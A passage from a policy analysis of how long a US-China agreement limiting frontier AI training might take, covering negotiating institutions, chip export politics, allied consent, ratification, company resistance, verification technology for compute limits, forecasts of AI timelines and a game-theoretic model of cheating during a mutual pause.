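CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, has the most experience of testing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI let it evaluate their models, but it cannot stop a release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head after four days over a past job at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations. Its nearest Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes, only some of which test models. He Lifeng runs trade policy, and China's foreign ministry lacks the rank to direct the security services or the army. Linton Brooks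 had a similar problem in the START talks, where his first Soviet counterpart had never seen a ballistic missile.

Asia Society says that the Geneva channel lapsed mainly because generalist diplomats ran it, though the trade war of 2025 seems at least as good an explanation. The new talks share the weakness Asia Society describes, since Bessent leads them with a small staff in a department that has seldom dealt with AI. Like Henry Kissinger in the private channel on SALT, he has the president's backing and can bypass the usual process, but Kissinger could draw on a committee that had already studied the missiles in detail.

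According to the analysis, the process is likely to take at least one to two years and produce a set of technical channels and narrow confidence-building measures rather than a single treaty. Nixon's agencies needed about six months to prepare for SALT, so the delay is likely to be longer this time. But it need not hold up everything. The two leaders agreed on the incident channel before anyone had decided who would run it, and some subjects already have specialists. American nuclear laboratories have been testing in classified conditions since April 2024 whether Anthropic's models could help with nuclear weapons, and China's official framework for AI safety lists the same danger. Either government could also begin preparing now, without waiting for the other.

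### Fixed terms and an open-ended one

Trump's government first held talks with China on AI 20 months after his inauguration. The equivalent gap for the Cold War presidents averaged a little over six months. The change of policy took up only part of the 20 months, since the two countries spent some of 2025 in a trade war, but Trump's government had inherited almost nothing from the Geneva talks.

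The next interruption will come in January 2029, when Trump leaves office. If Asia Society is right that the arrangements will take one to two years, counting from mid-2026, they would be ready between mid-2027 and mid-2028 at the earliest. The later date falls during a presidential election campaign, and Ford put off SALT II during such a campaign.

Xi has led China since 2012 and faces no term limit, so Beijing is unlikely to pause for a policy review, just as Moscow was while Andrei Gromyko was foreign minister. But the officials below Xi can still change. The Chinese armed forces have been purged repeatedly, and in March 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences dropped a former head of the military's science commission from its list of members. If Xi turned out to be the obstacle to an agreement, nobody could say when he would leave office.

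In the INF talks the longest wait was for a leader who would accept different terms. The troop talks in Vienna went without attention from the top for a decade, but lack of attention is not the problem now. Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026 and expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump told Xi the two countries would have no problem "as long as you and I are in charge". But in Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). Trump said that they both favoured minimum guardrails, which they had not defined, and that he would not allow strong regulation (BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails"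 for AI at Third Summit*).

So the wait for a willing leader has recurred, at least on the American side. It could end sooner than the Soviet one did, because a president can change his mind after an accident and voters will choose another in 2028, though the next president may be no keener on limits.

### Chips as the price

Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) had already complained that the United States was calling for cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. Beijing has not made AI talks conditional on lifting the restrictions, so this is not yet linkage. But the September session was held within the trade negotiations, where the same officials bargain over tariffs and exports, and the two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January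 2027. If the truce collapsed, the AI talks could easily stop too.

Linkage would be hard to avoid in talks about actual limits. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot judge the safety of a model without access to it, and American officials can read that as a request for the technology. China would also have reason to ask for chips in return for any cap on training, much as Moscow asked for limits on missile defence in return for START. Moscow's demand held up START for 54 of the 109 months of negotiation. The length of a similar delay over chips would depend partly on Chinese industry, because a relaxation of American controls is worth less to Beijing as Chinese chips improve. Bessent says that China has ordered few of the second-tier Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own, and that it is probably many years behind.

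### Would the chipmaking countries have to agree?

The dialogue and the incident channel need only the two governments' consent. A cap on training inside the United States and China would not legally need an ally's signature either. Allies would matter if the two sides wanted to check the cap by counting chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, South Korean firms make much of the memory used with them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. Their sales records would be the best evidence of how much compute each side had. Companies could also avoid the cap by moving training to data centres in countries that had not signed.

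Washington could get some of this without asking its allies, since its export rules already claim authority over foreign chips made with American technology. But it has usually preferred that allies act themselves. After it restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, Japan's matching rules took effect nine and a half months later, and the Dutch rules after nearly eleven months. Those governments were being asked to restrict their own companies' exports, which is harder than loosening restrictions. If an agreement with Beijing required them to loosen the rules, their companies would presumably be glad, though the governments might resent hearing about it late, as West Germany's government did over the NPT.

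Taiwan is a harder case because Beijing claims it as Chinese territory, so it could not join an agreement as a state. The 1963 test ban got around a similar problem by letting governments sign in any of three capitals. East Germany could join in Moscow without American recognition, and Taiwan could join in Washington without Soviet recognition. That worked because Beijing was not a party. If China were part of an AI agreement, a private commitment by TSMC might be easier to arrange than Taiwan's membership.

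Getting allied consent should therefore cause no delay at first and perhaps a year's delay later, compared with the 30 months Washington spent persuading its allies over the NPT. This estimate would be too low if China insisted on its preferred forum. Beijing wants to settle AI governance through the United Nations and a new world AI organisation in Shanghai, and Yuyuan Tantian's third item for November was to let more countries be heard.

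### Sixty-seven votes, or a new law

Nothing agreed so far needs Senate approval. Trump can open an incident channel on his own authority, as Kennedy did with the hotline. His successor can also close it on his own authority or stop answering, which is roughly what happened to the Geneva talks.

A binding limit on training raises a legal question that the missile treaties did not. The 1961 law that sends limits on armaments to Congress may not cover a commercial model in a private data centre. Even if it doesn't, the president would need legal authority to impose the limit on companies. The executive order of June 2026 only encourages developers to submit their most capable models for up to 30 days of classified testing before release. Existing law gives the government some power over who may use a model. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export rules to bar foreign nationals from an Anthropic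 model, Fable 5. But a ceiling on training compute would probably need new legislation.

A treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate, while an ordinary law needs simple majorities in both houses and, in practice, usually 60 senators to end debate. The Senate approved New START with only 71 votes, and an AI treaty would have no earlier AI treaty to build on. Ratification is unlikely to delay the early steps, but for a real limit it is likely to take at least as long as it did in the Cold War. In China the party leadership controls the body that approves treaties, so a vote there is unlikely to hold up something Xi wants. Leaving a treaty unratified can still be a convenient way to delay. China signed the complete test ban in 1996, and neither Beijing nor Washington has ratified it.

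### Companies that own what would be limited

The superpowers bargained over weapons they owned. Contractors built the missiles, but governments were their only customers, and a company that lost one contract could hope for another. Private firms build frontier AI and sell it worldwide, and an agreement would restrict the product their revenue depends on. Asia Society calls AI the first technology of such importance that governments neither developed nor incubated. Small teams inside the laboratories have most of the expertise, so negotiators would need their help to write workable rules.

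The companies disagree with one another. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have required safety precautions for large models, while Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 Nvidia condemned a planned American rule that capped chip exports to most countries, while Anthropic asked the government to keep the rule and tighten it. The government dropped the rule. Firms for and against limits will both have access to the officials who write the American position. Asia Society expects the industry to resist even the classified testing, partly because some see voluntary review as the start of a licensing system.

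Chinese companies are more exposed to government pressure, though they can resist too. When Beijing began to take stock of the data its large technology firms hold, it reportedly met opposition.

The closest precedent is the chemical weapons ban of 1993, which lets international inspectors into private chemical plants. The main American chemical industry association helped work out the inspections and lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty. But its members did not make chemical weapons, and the treaty would restrict trade with countries that did not join. An AI company would be accepting a limit on its main business. It might still do so if the limit bound its Chinese competitors equally. This is one reason to think companies could consent quickly once the two governments had agreed on terms, but very slowly before then.

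On balance, this delay is new and probably adds time. The best evidence is the June order, which stayed voluntary even though it involves far less than an international inspector would ask for.

### Is the rivalry itself the obstacle?

On a more pessimistic view, none of these delays matters much, because the two countries will never agree to limit frontier AI. Each expects AI to decide economic and military power, so the leader has no reason to stop and the other has no reason to accept staying behind for good. Inspection makes agreement harder, because a team checking a training run might learn how to copy it. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the gain from cheating is very large and monitoring reveals a great deal, so there may be no level of monitoring that both deters cheating and is safe to allow.

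Bessent's remarks in November support this view. He said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". The agreements of 2026 are weak evidence against it, because they required neither side to give anything up. Xi's interest in safety is also weak evidence, because the country that is behind has the most to gain from slowing the leader down. Moscow had the same incentive when it campaigned against American missile defence.

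The Cold War record counts against the strongest version of the argument, though it doesn't settle the matter. The United States and the Soviet Union were more hostile to each other than the United States and China are now, and each believed that superiority in weapons might decide the contest. They limited some of those weapons anyway, mostly after each had enough to destroy the other and a further lead mattered less. AI may never reach a similar point, or may reach it only when one side is far ahead. Rivals have also found it easier to keep a weapon from third parties than to limit their own. That is how the NPT came about, though dealing with allies and agreeing on the wording still took years. The United States and China both have reason to keep AI that could help design a biological weapon away from terrorists, and agreeing to do so would not require either to fall behind.

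The rivalry between the US and China looks like the main obstacle today to a limit on their own AI training. Even if the agencies were ready, the allies were satisfied and 67 senators were willing to approve a treaty, Trump would still oppose strong regulation, and his government would still regard the American lead as a defence.

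## Could verification for AI be designed faster?

Engineers can develop ways to verify a limit on AI training while governments still disagree about having one. Most proposals focus on chips. Software and data are easy to copy or hide, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity and come from a handful of factories. Inspectors would need to know where the chips are and what they are computing.

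*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work on AI far beyond human ability. The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common number format, so a thousand of them running at half that rate would reach the limit in 23 days. The limit is deliberately low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations.

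### Finding and counting the chips

Each government would begin by declaring how many chips it has and where, much as the two sides described their missiles before signing START. Factory records would show where new chips went. But according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), self-reporting does not replace outside checks, and the existing stock is hard to trace. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but the sites it had identified held only 15 per cent of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments should be able to find more.

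Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The thousand chips in the example above would use about 1 megawatt, so a government could break the draft treaty's limit in a building that satellites might miss. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that enforcement would fail first at hidden sites as the computing needed for a violation shrinks.

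*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes visits to count chips at a declared site as established but invasive, and video tours directed by an auditor as somewhat less invasive. A newer method limits how far a chip can be from a trusted server by timing its reply to a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond and must go both ways, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. This could show, without a site visit, that a chip sold to Singapore had not gone to Beijing.

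### Checking what the chips compute

Counting chips does not show whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Several groups propose recording a data centre's work in a form that reveals nothing, then checking samples of it later. The version below combines a device described in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) with the jointly overseen facility proposed in the Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025).

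1. A device on the cables in and out of the data centre computes a hash of everything that passes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal them.
2. The inspecting government receives only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
3. Later the inspecting government picks some hashes at random, and the owner must bring the matching data to a sealed facility that both sides oversee.
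4. Computers there confirm that the data fit the hashes, then re-run the declared work to see whether it gives the same results.
5. The facility releases only an answer whose form both sides agreed beforehand, such as whether a run stayed under the limit.

Random sampling keeps the cost down. If a share p of the records is false and inspectors check k of them, the chance of catching at least one false record is

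1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With one record in a thousand false, 3,200 checks give a 96 per cent chance, however much traffic the data centre handles.

Neither side would trust the other's chips inside the recording device, so Cankaya and colleagues split the light beam that carries the hashes, which lets the owner see everything the inspecting side receives. Their device monitors the building's connection to the outside world, so smuggling out the results of secret work would be hard, but the work itself would still be possible. Other proposals add power meters. If the declared work explained only two-thirds of the electricity the chips had used, inspectors would ask about the rest.

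The re-running step has an unsolved problem. The same AI computation can give slightly different results when run twice, so the checkers must decide how much difference to allow, and a cheater could hide information within that margin.

### What could inspectors use today?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible methods into six layers, any of which could in principle verify an agreement alone if governments built it fully.

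| Layer | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record what they run | Unsolved technical problems; owners might have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips | Can go onto existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices test the declared workload | Can go onto existing chips, but analysis needs separate trusted computers |
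| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Ready; depends on how many people know, and their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Ready; depends on whether staff can lie undetected |
| National intelligence | Agencies spy on each other's projects | In use; hard for a third party to confirm |

The three methods that rely on people need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the three technical methods until research makes substantial progress.

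The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft does not depend on that research. Koopmanschap and Barten write that it would move chips into monitored buildings and at first give inspectors continuous physical access to them. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and the inspectors would check that they stayed off. Scher and colleagues believe this would be enough if governments adopted it today, though they admit that the political will does not exist. It would also depend on finding the chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that cheats might use small secret data centres, which monitoring of declared chips cannot cover.

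In the INF talks, a total ban was easier to verify than a limit. The same is true of AI chips, because a chip without power can't be training anything, and verification is harder if the chips stay in use. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres, and that new verification tools would let them reopen. Research would therefore do more to reduce what countries give up under an agreement than to make one possible, although how much they must give up could decide whether any of them sign.

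### How long would the technical methods take?

Harack and colleagues estimate that governments could verify rules on computing in data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. A table in their report marks verification of such rules as "no" today and "yes" after five years of effort, so "a few" may mean as many as five. They deliberately assumed a hard case, in which developers can spread training over many small sites, better algorithms make each chip go further, and the rules must cover secret military and intelligence work. An agreement that exempted military work might be ready sooner. Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons.

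The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a shorter estimate in *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which Washington and Beijing jointly regulate AI. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the scenario allows one to two years to develop the verification technology and proposes tracking 98.5 per cent of chips. By Epoch's count, that would leave about 300,000 chips untracked, which would matter a great deal under a limit as low as 10²⁴ operations.

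Figures in weeks or months refer to smaller tasks. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version of their device in a few months. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft, calls for a system that engineers could deploy in "weeks or months, not years", but this is a design requirement, not a forecast. None of the estimates includes the time to negotiate the rules, and all come from people who want verification to happen and may be optimistic.

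By 2026, a small group of engineers was building some of the equipment, according to *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026). One of their firms, Amodo, is building a pilot that taps the network of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and re-runs the work, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Another, Lucid Computing, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers and lets a government-funded team attack it. The team controls the test plan and publishes what fails.

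A separate demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic tested privacy protections. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) reports that the parties inspected the same code and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data to one another. The demonstration used confidential computing, a commercial technology that seals data inside a chip while the chip works on them. Harack thinks this is good enough to start with for commercial models but would not rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break in. The device that Cankaya and colleagues propose has to work in data centres with around 100,000 chips, so success on a few racks would leave much unproven.

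### Work that can start before an agreement

Research, prototyping and hostile testing can proceed without a treaty. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP) proposed that CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, form a consortium with industry to build test sites, run prize competitions and construct one fully verifiable data centre. IFP also wants Washington to use the new dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures jointly. Officials could also practise verification by enforcing export controls, since they already need to know whether chips are where the buyer said.

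*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a study of what AI could borrow from the nuclear treaties, recommends building an incomplete system early, with legal powers that let governments close the gaps quickly once they want to. The START negotiators did something similar in 1989, when they tested inspection measures before the treaty was ready. Some of this work has to be joint, because Beijing would have little reason to trust a device that only Americans had tested, however good it was. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how to do research that both countries would trust.

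AI tools should speed up the parts of verification research that consist of code and text. IFP cites a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 per cent, against 23 per cent for two human researchers, when both had five to seven days. Much verification research is similar work, such as writing software to re-run computations or looking for ways to fool a power meter. AI systems can also write proofs that a computer can check, which is especially useful between rivals. If an American model wrote a proof that a program does only what the two sides agreed, Beijing could check the proof without trusting the model.

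Drafting could go faster too, though IFP gives no measurements for it. An AI model comparing the Vladivostok memorandum with the American position might well have noticed the missing word "ballistic". It would have helped less with START's last 104 issues, which were mainly held up because negotiators needed permission from a capital. AI also helps people trying to cheat, so faster research will not necessarily lead sooner to a system that both sides trust.

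Some verification work has to be done on site. New chips take years to design and produce, and security features built into them could not protect the chips already in use. The working draft therefore relies on devices that engineers can add to existing servers, ideally for less than one per cent of the servers' cost. People would still have to install the wiring, search for hidden transmitters and watch who enters. The draft assumes that seals and cameras cannot replace guards and inspections in the foreseeable future. Finding staff need not take long, since the Pentagon picked about 200 INF inspectors in little more than two months. A jointly overseen data centre would probably take longer, because each side would want to watch the other build it.

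The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as evidence. A hash that does not match could mean cheating, a software error or a faulty chip. The agreement would soon collapse if every fault counted as a violation, but it would deter nobody if a government that cheated could always blame a fault. Tests can show how often innocent errors occur, but only negotiators can settle how many errors a government must explain and what it must open to inspection if its explanation is poor.

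### Does better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that it can. Suppose each country had to declare every training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. To check a run, the monitors would want to know how many chips the site had, how they were connected and how busy they were. They could also use this information to work out how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks were and which sites served the armed forces. Better analysis would catch more cheating but also reveal more secrets, including from old data that a government had stored until its AI improved.

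The inspected government would respond by handing over less, which would leave more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement at home would use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which would expose still more. Daley gives an example of this use of doubt from the test ban debates. A country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but opponents of a ban made the assumptions most favourable to the cheat about geology and how well the digging could be hidden.

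Harack argues that a computer can inspect more discreetly than a person, because both sides can read its code in advance and it keeps only what the code tells it to keep. The hash-based designs rest on the same idea. They protect the contents of a training run well, but the number and timing of hashes would presumably still show when a data centre was busy. Daley accepts that such tools can reduce what leaks but says that they cannot control what intelligence agencies infer by combining the results with other sources.

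Another reply in the working draft is that verification does not have to be perfect, because a single detection is enough to expose a government that cheats in secret. The risk of being caught may still not deter a government that expects AI to give it a lasting military advantage.

The Cold War record only partly supports Daley. The American INF team's "nightmare, dream" cycle of imagining ways to cheat and adding safeguards is close to what Daley describes. In the test ban talks, however, better instruments probably helped reduce the number of inspections Washington wanted. The INF cycle also ended within months once the two leaders wanted a treaty and the terms became simpler. Daley's loop seems likely to run longest when a government is unsure whether it wants an agreement, as Washington is about AI limits in late 2026.

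Daley proposes three remedies, expecting them to slow the loop but not stop it. Designers would measure what each monitoring method reveals beyond its intended answer and let the inspected side audit the measurements. Independent teams would test supposed ways of cheating in advance, using assumptions both sides had accepted, so that opponents could not raise them as new discoveries when a deal was close. Joint trials would run in short cycles, because a group like the seismologists who spent two decades preparing for the test ban would be far too slow.

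### Would either country let inspectors in?

Soviet leaders often refused inspections that the Americans already knew how to carry out, and better instruments would not have changed their minds. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by how much they need the inspected country's cooperation. Satellites and intelligence need little or none. Inspectors' visits need permission, and monitoring hardware needs rules about the chips. Almost every method that would reveal the size of a training run requires the country's consent.

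The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear sites in China under a treaty, alongside China's own nuclear authorities, and *Local detours on a narrow path* suggests this as a precedent for AI. But China, as a recognised nuclear power, chooses which civil plants to offer for inspection, and an AI agreement would achieve little if each side could choose which data centres to leave out. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points to Beijing's strong commitment to sovereignty. It also criticises the AI Futures Project for imagining an American president who could quickly compel the AI companies, negotiate reciprocal inspections and bind the country for a decade.

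The United States accepted Soviet monitors at a missile plant in Utah, but it dropped its demand to search any suspect Soviet site rather than allow the same at home. Data centres would raise that problem again because they belong to private companies, hold customers' data and may run work for the armed forces. When asked in 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, Vice President J. D. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. That concern is a reason to want inspectors in China, but China would expect to inspect data centres in Virginia and Texas in return.

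Each government might accept visits to an agreed list of commercial data centres, with inspectors allowed to see the chips and wiring but not the data. Military and intelligence sites would be much harder to open, and a government that meant to cheat would have good reason to put its chips there. The 1963 solution of banning only what each side can observe from outside would mean limiting the number or size of large data centres. Satellites could check much of that, but each country could still train whatever it liked in the data centres it kept.

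## How much time would an AI agreement have?

The United States first tested a missile with several independently aimed warheads (MIRVs) on 16 August 1968, six weeks before the date Kosygin had proposed for opening talks on long-range missiles. By the time Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I in May 1972, the United States had been installing such missiles for nearly two years, and the agreement did not limit them.

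### The warheads that SALT I left out

A ban on MIRVs had to be agreed before either side had tested the weapon enough to rely on it. According to Kieninger's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (2016), American officials thought that satellites and radar could detect flight tests. But once the missiles were in their silos, only inspectors could have counted the warheads, and Moscow refused to admit any. Raymond Garthoff believed that President Johnson would have proposed banning MIRVs and missile defences together if the invasion of Czechoslovakia had not delayed the talks. By June 1969, five months before the talks opened, the Americans had flown seven MIRV tests on Minuteman missiles and scheduled 21 more for the following year.

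An earlier start might not have been enough, because Nixon wanted MIRVs. The Soviet Union was catching up in launchers, and he hoped to keep a lead in technology. In April 1969 Senator Edward Brooke called for a moratorium on MIRV tests, and Kissinger advised Nixon that it would limit his options. Gerard Smith, the chief negotiator, drafted a "Stop Where We Are" proposal that would have frozen launchers and banned MIRVs, but Nixon forbade him to present it.

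In 1970 Washington proposed to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs but not their production, with on-site inspections. Moscow proposed to ban production and deployment but not testing, with no inspections. The American terms would have let the United States, which had already tested MIRVs, go on making them, while the Soviet terms would have let the Soviet Union catch up. The Nixon administration's own briefing notes, *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), blame the Soviet counterproposal for the failure to agree. Kieninger argues that Kissinger added the demand for inspections because he knew Moscow would refuse it. That fits Nixon's remark to Kissinger in October 1969 that MIRVs were the only issue "we really want to hold the line on".

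Leaving MIRVs unrestricted soon hurt the United States. Washington had accepted a lower launcher ceiling than Moscow's because its missiles were more advanced and carried more warheads, according to the Department of Defense history. In 1974 the Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs on bigger missiles, and it was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. William Hyland, a former National Security Council staff member, later called the choice not to limit MIRVs "a truly fateful decision" that harmed American security, according to Arms Control Wonk (2009).

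Leaving multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) out of SALT I also made later cuts harder to check. START I needed inspections of covered warheads largely because one missile could carry ten. Both governments had built their forces around the new missiles, which pushed the superpowers' arsenals past 10,000 warheads. According to Arms Control Wonk (2016), the two sides were not willing to give them up until about fifteen years after SALT I.

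### Forecasts as deadlines

An AI agreement could come too late in the same way if systems that surpass human experts arrive before it is signed. Forecasts published in 2026 differ by more than twenty years, partly because they concern different milestones. The shortest come from people who expect AI to speed up AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human team in the world. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

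The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which polled AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, in April and May 2026. It asked when AI would outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The last column of the table measures time from December 2026.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Years left |
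|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers better than the best human team | 2027 | about 1 or less |
| Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, cited by IFP | Fully automated AI research | by 2028 | 1 to 2 |
| Patel | AI equal to the best experts in every field | by 2030 | 1 to 3 |
| METR, which evaluates AI models, cited by IFP | Over 99% of AI research tasks automated | by 2032 | about 5 |
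| Ege Erdil, AI researcher | Full automation | 2040 (median) | about 13 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Better than nine in ten professionals | 2047 (median) | about 20 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 (median) | about 23 |

The late dates deserve somewhat less weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The institute's panel also answered before AI's run of major mathematical results that autumn. But AI could automate research quickly and still take decades to master every office job, so the late dates are not necessarily wrong.

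Governments also need not plan around the median forecast. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil, whose median date is 2040, still gives about a 20 per cent chance that an explosion in AI capability produces systems better than any human expert before 2029. The other debater, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts that chance above 50 per cent.

### Four years to a signature

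Guest estimated in 2023 that the United States and China would need about four years to sign an agreement restricting large training runs, with a 90 per cent range of two to eight. The four years start when officials and the public in both countries are worried enough about extreme AI risks to make drastic measures possible. The estimate also assumes that both governments then negotiate in earnest. Guest put the chance of that at only about 40 per cent, even with a strong push from advocates.

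The estimate started from a weighted average of five groups of past agreements:

| Group | Average years | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet and US-Russian strategic nuclear agreements | 3.4 | 10% |
| SALT I, the INF Treaty and the NPT | 3.9 | 20% |
| Richer countries' inspection agreements with the IAEA | 9.4 | 20% |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 2.9 | 20% |
| Those on security that a great power proposed | 3.2 | 30% |

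The average is 4.5 years, or 3.3 without the IAEA agreements. Guest settled on four years, mainly because frightened leaders would hurry. Language models might also help negotiators find compromises, but AI would be somewhat harder to verify than most nuclear weapons.

The INF Treaty took six years and START I took nine, both longer than Guest's upper limit of four. But Guest starts counting when both governments want an agreement, and the equivalent Cold War periods were shorter. The INF negotiators finished nine and a half months after Gorbachev dropped his condition about missile defence, and the START negotiators took 22 months from a similar point. Four years looks long by comparison, but those negotiators had already spent years drafting, and an AI agreement would have no predecessor. Four years is therefore a reasonable guess for a treaty with detailed inspections. A simple freeze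 could probably come sooner.

If serious talks had begun in December 2026, the central estimate would put the signing at the end of 2030, after the dates given by Patel and the AI Futures Project and only a year or two before METR's. The panel's dates would leave time for several treaties, but a sequence that started with the incident channel of September 2026 and took as long as the one from the hotline to the INF Treaty would end in early 2051.

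### A clock that runs during the pause

Signing an agreement would not remove the time pressure. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a mutual pause, explains why an agreement can weaken even if everyone complies. In the model, two countries, one six months behind the other, stop improving their AI for 36 months. They keep adding chips, and each country's compute doubles every six months.

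If the country that is behind secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. That is twice its original lag, because most of its progress comes from learning what the leader has already done, and this slows as the gap closes. A year into the pause, the same secret programme would have four times the compute and would need 8.6 months. After two years it would need 5.7 months, so the leader would have less than half as much time to notice and respond, even though the capability gap had not changed.

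Monitoring has to catch the cheat within that window, which Gan calls w. If inspectors uncover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of catching it in time is

1 − e^(−mw)

A country that complies gets a payoff C. One that cheats and is not caught in time gets T, and one that is caught ends up in an open race worth R. Cheating does not pay if

mw ≥ ln[(T − R) ÷ (C − R)]

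Gan sets each country's payoff at 2.5 if both cooperate, 3.2 if it cheats undetected and 1 if both race. Deterring cheating then takes at least a 32 per cent chance of detection, which means the monthly detection rate multiplied by the window in months must be at least 0.383. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 times the detection rate, and neither country will give up more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. That caps the rate at 0.056 a month, so the window must last at least about 6.9 months. The real window falls below that at month 18.9, and from then on the two countries would refuse to accept enough monitoring to deter cheating.

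If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.4 months would be enough and cooperation would hold until month 31.8. So little of the 36-month pause would then remain that development would restart before a cheater could catch up. The window would still become too short in a longer pause, such as the five-year one in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario, because Gan's equations put it below 3.4 months soon after month 36.

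| Change to Gan's example | Last month cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The second country has as much compute as the leader | never |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| AI would take 36 months instead of 18 to go from automating coding to surpassing all scientists | 19.1 |

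The date depends most on compute growth and the cost of monitoring. People can at least measure compute growth. If the two governments also stopped adding chips, the window would not shrink, though they would be giving up much more. Nobody knows what monitoring would cost, and Gan counts only the resources spent on it, not the military secrets that inspectors might learn.

Gan acknowledges choosing the payoffs rather than estimating them, and the results depend heavily on them. In the main example, governments believe that a race carries a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe, but the underlying simulation gives 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, restarting the race after catching a cheat would at first be so dangerous that the threat to do so would not be believable. Cooperation would then hold only from about month 6 to month 10.

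The example also assumes that being overtaken is a serious loss in itself. But in the simulation, a leader that waited out the whole pause while the other country cheated would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. If only that milestone mattered, cheating would bring no decisive advantage. The 18.9 months are therefore best read as an illustration. The finding that the window shrinks as the stock of chips grows is more reliable, because it depends only on more compute making research faster.

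### Would delay cost more than it did with missiles?

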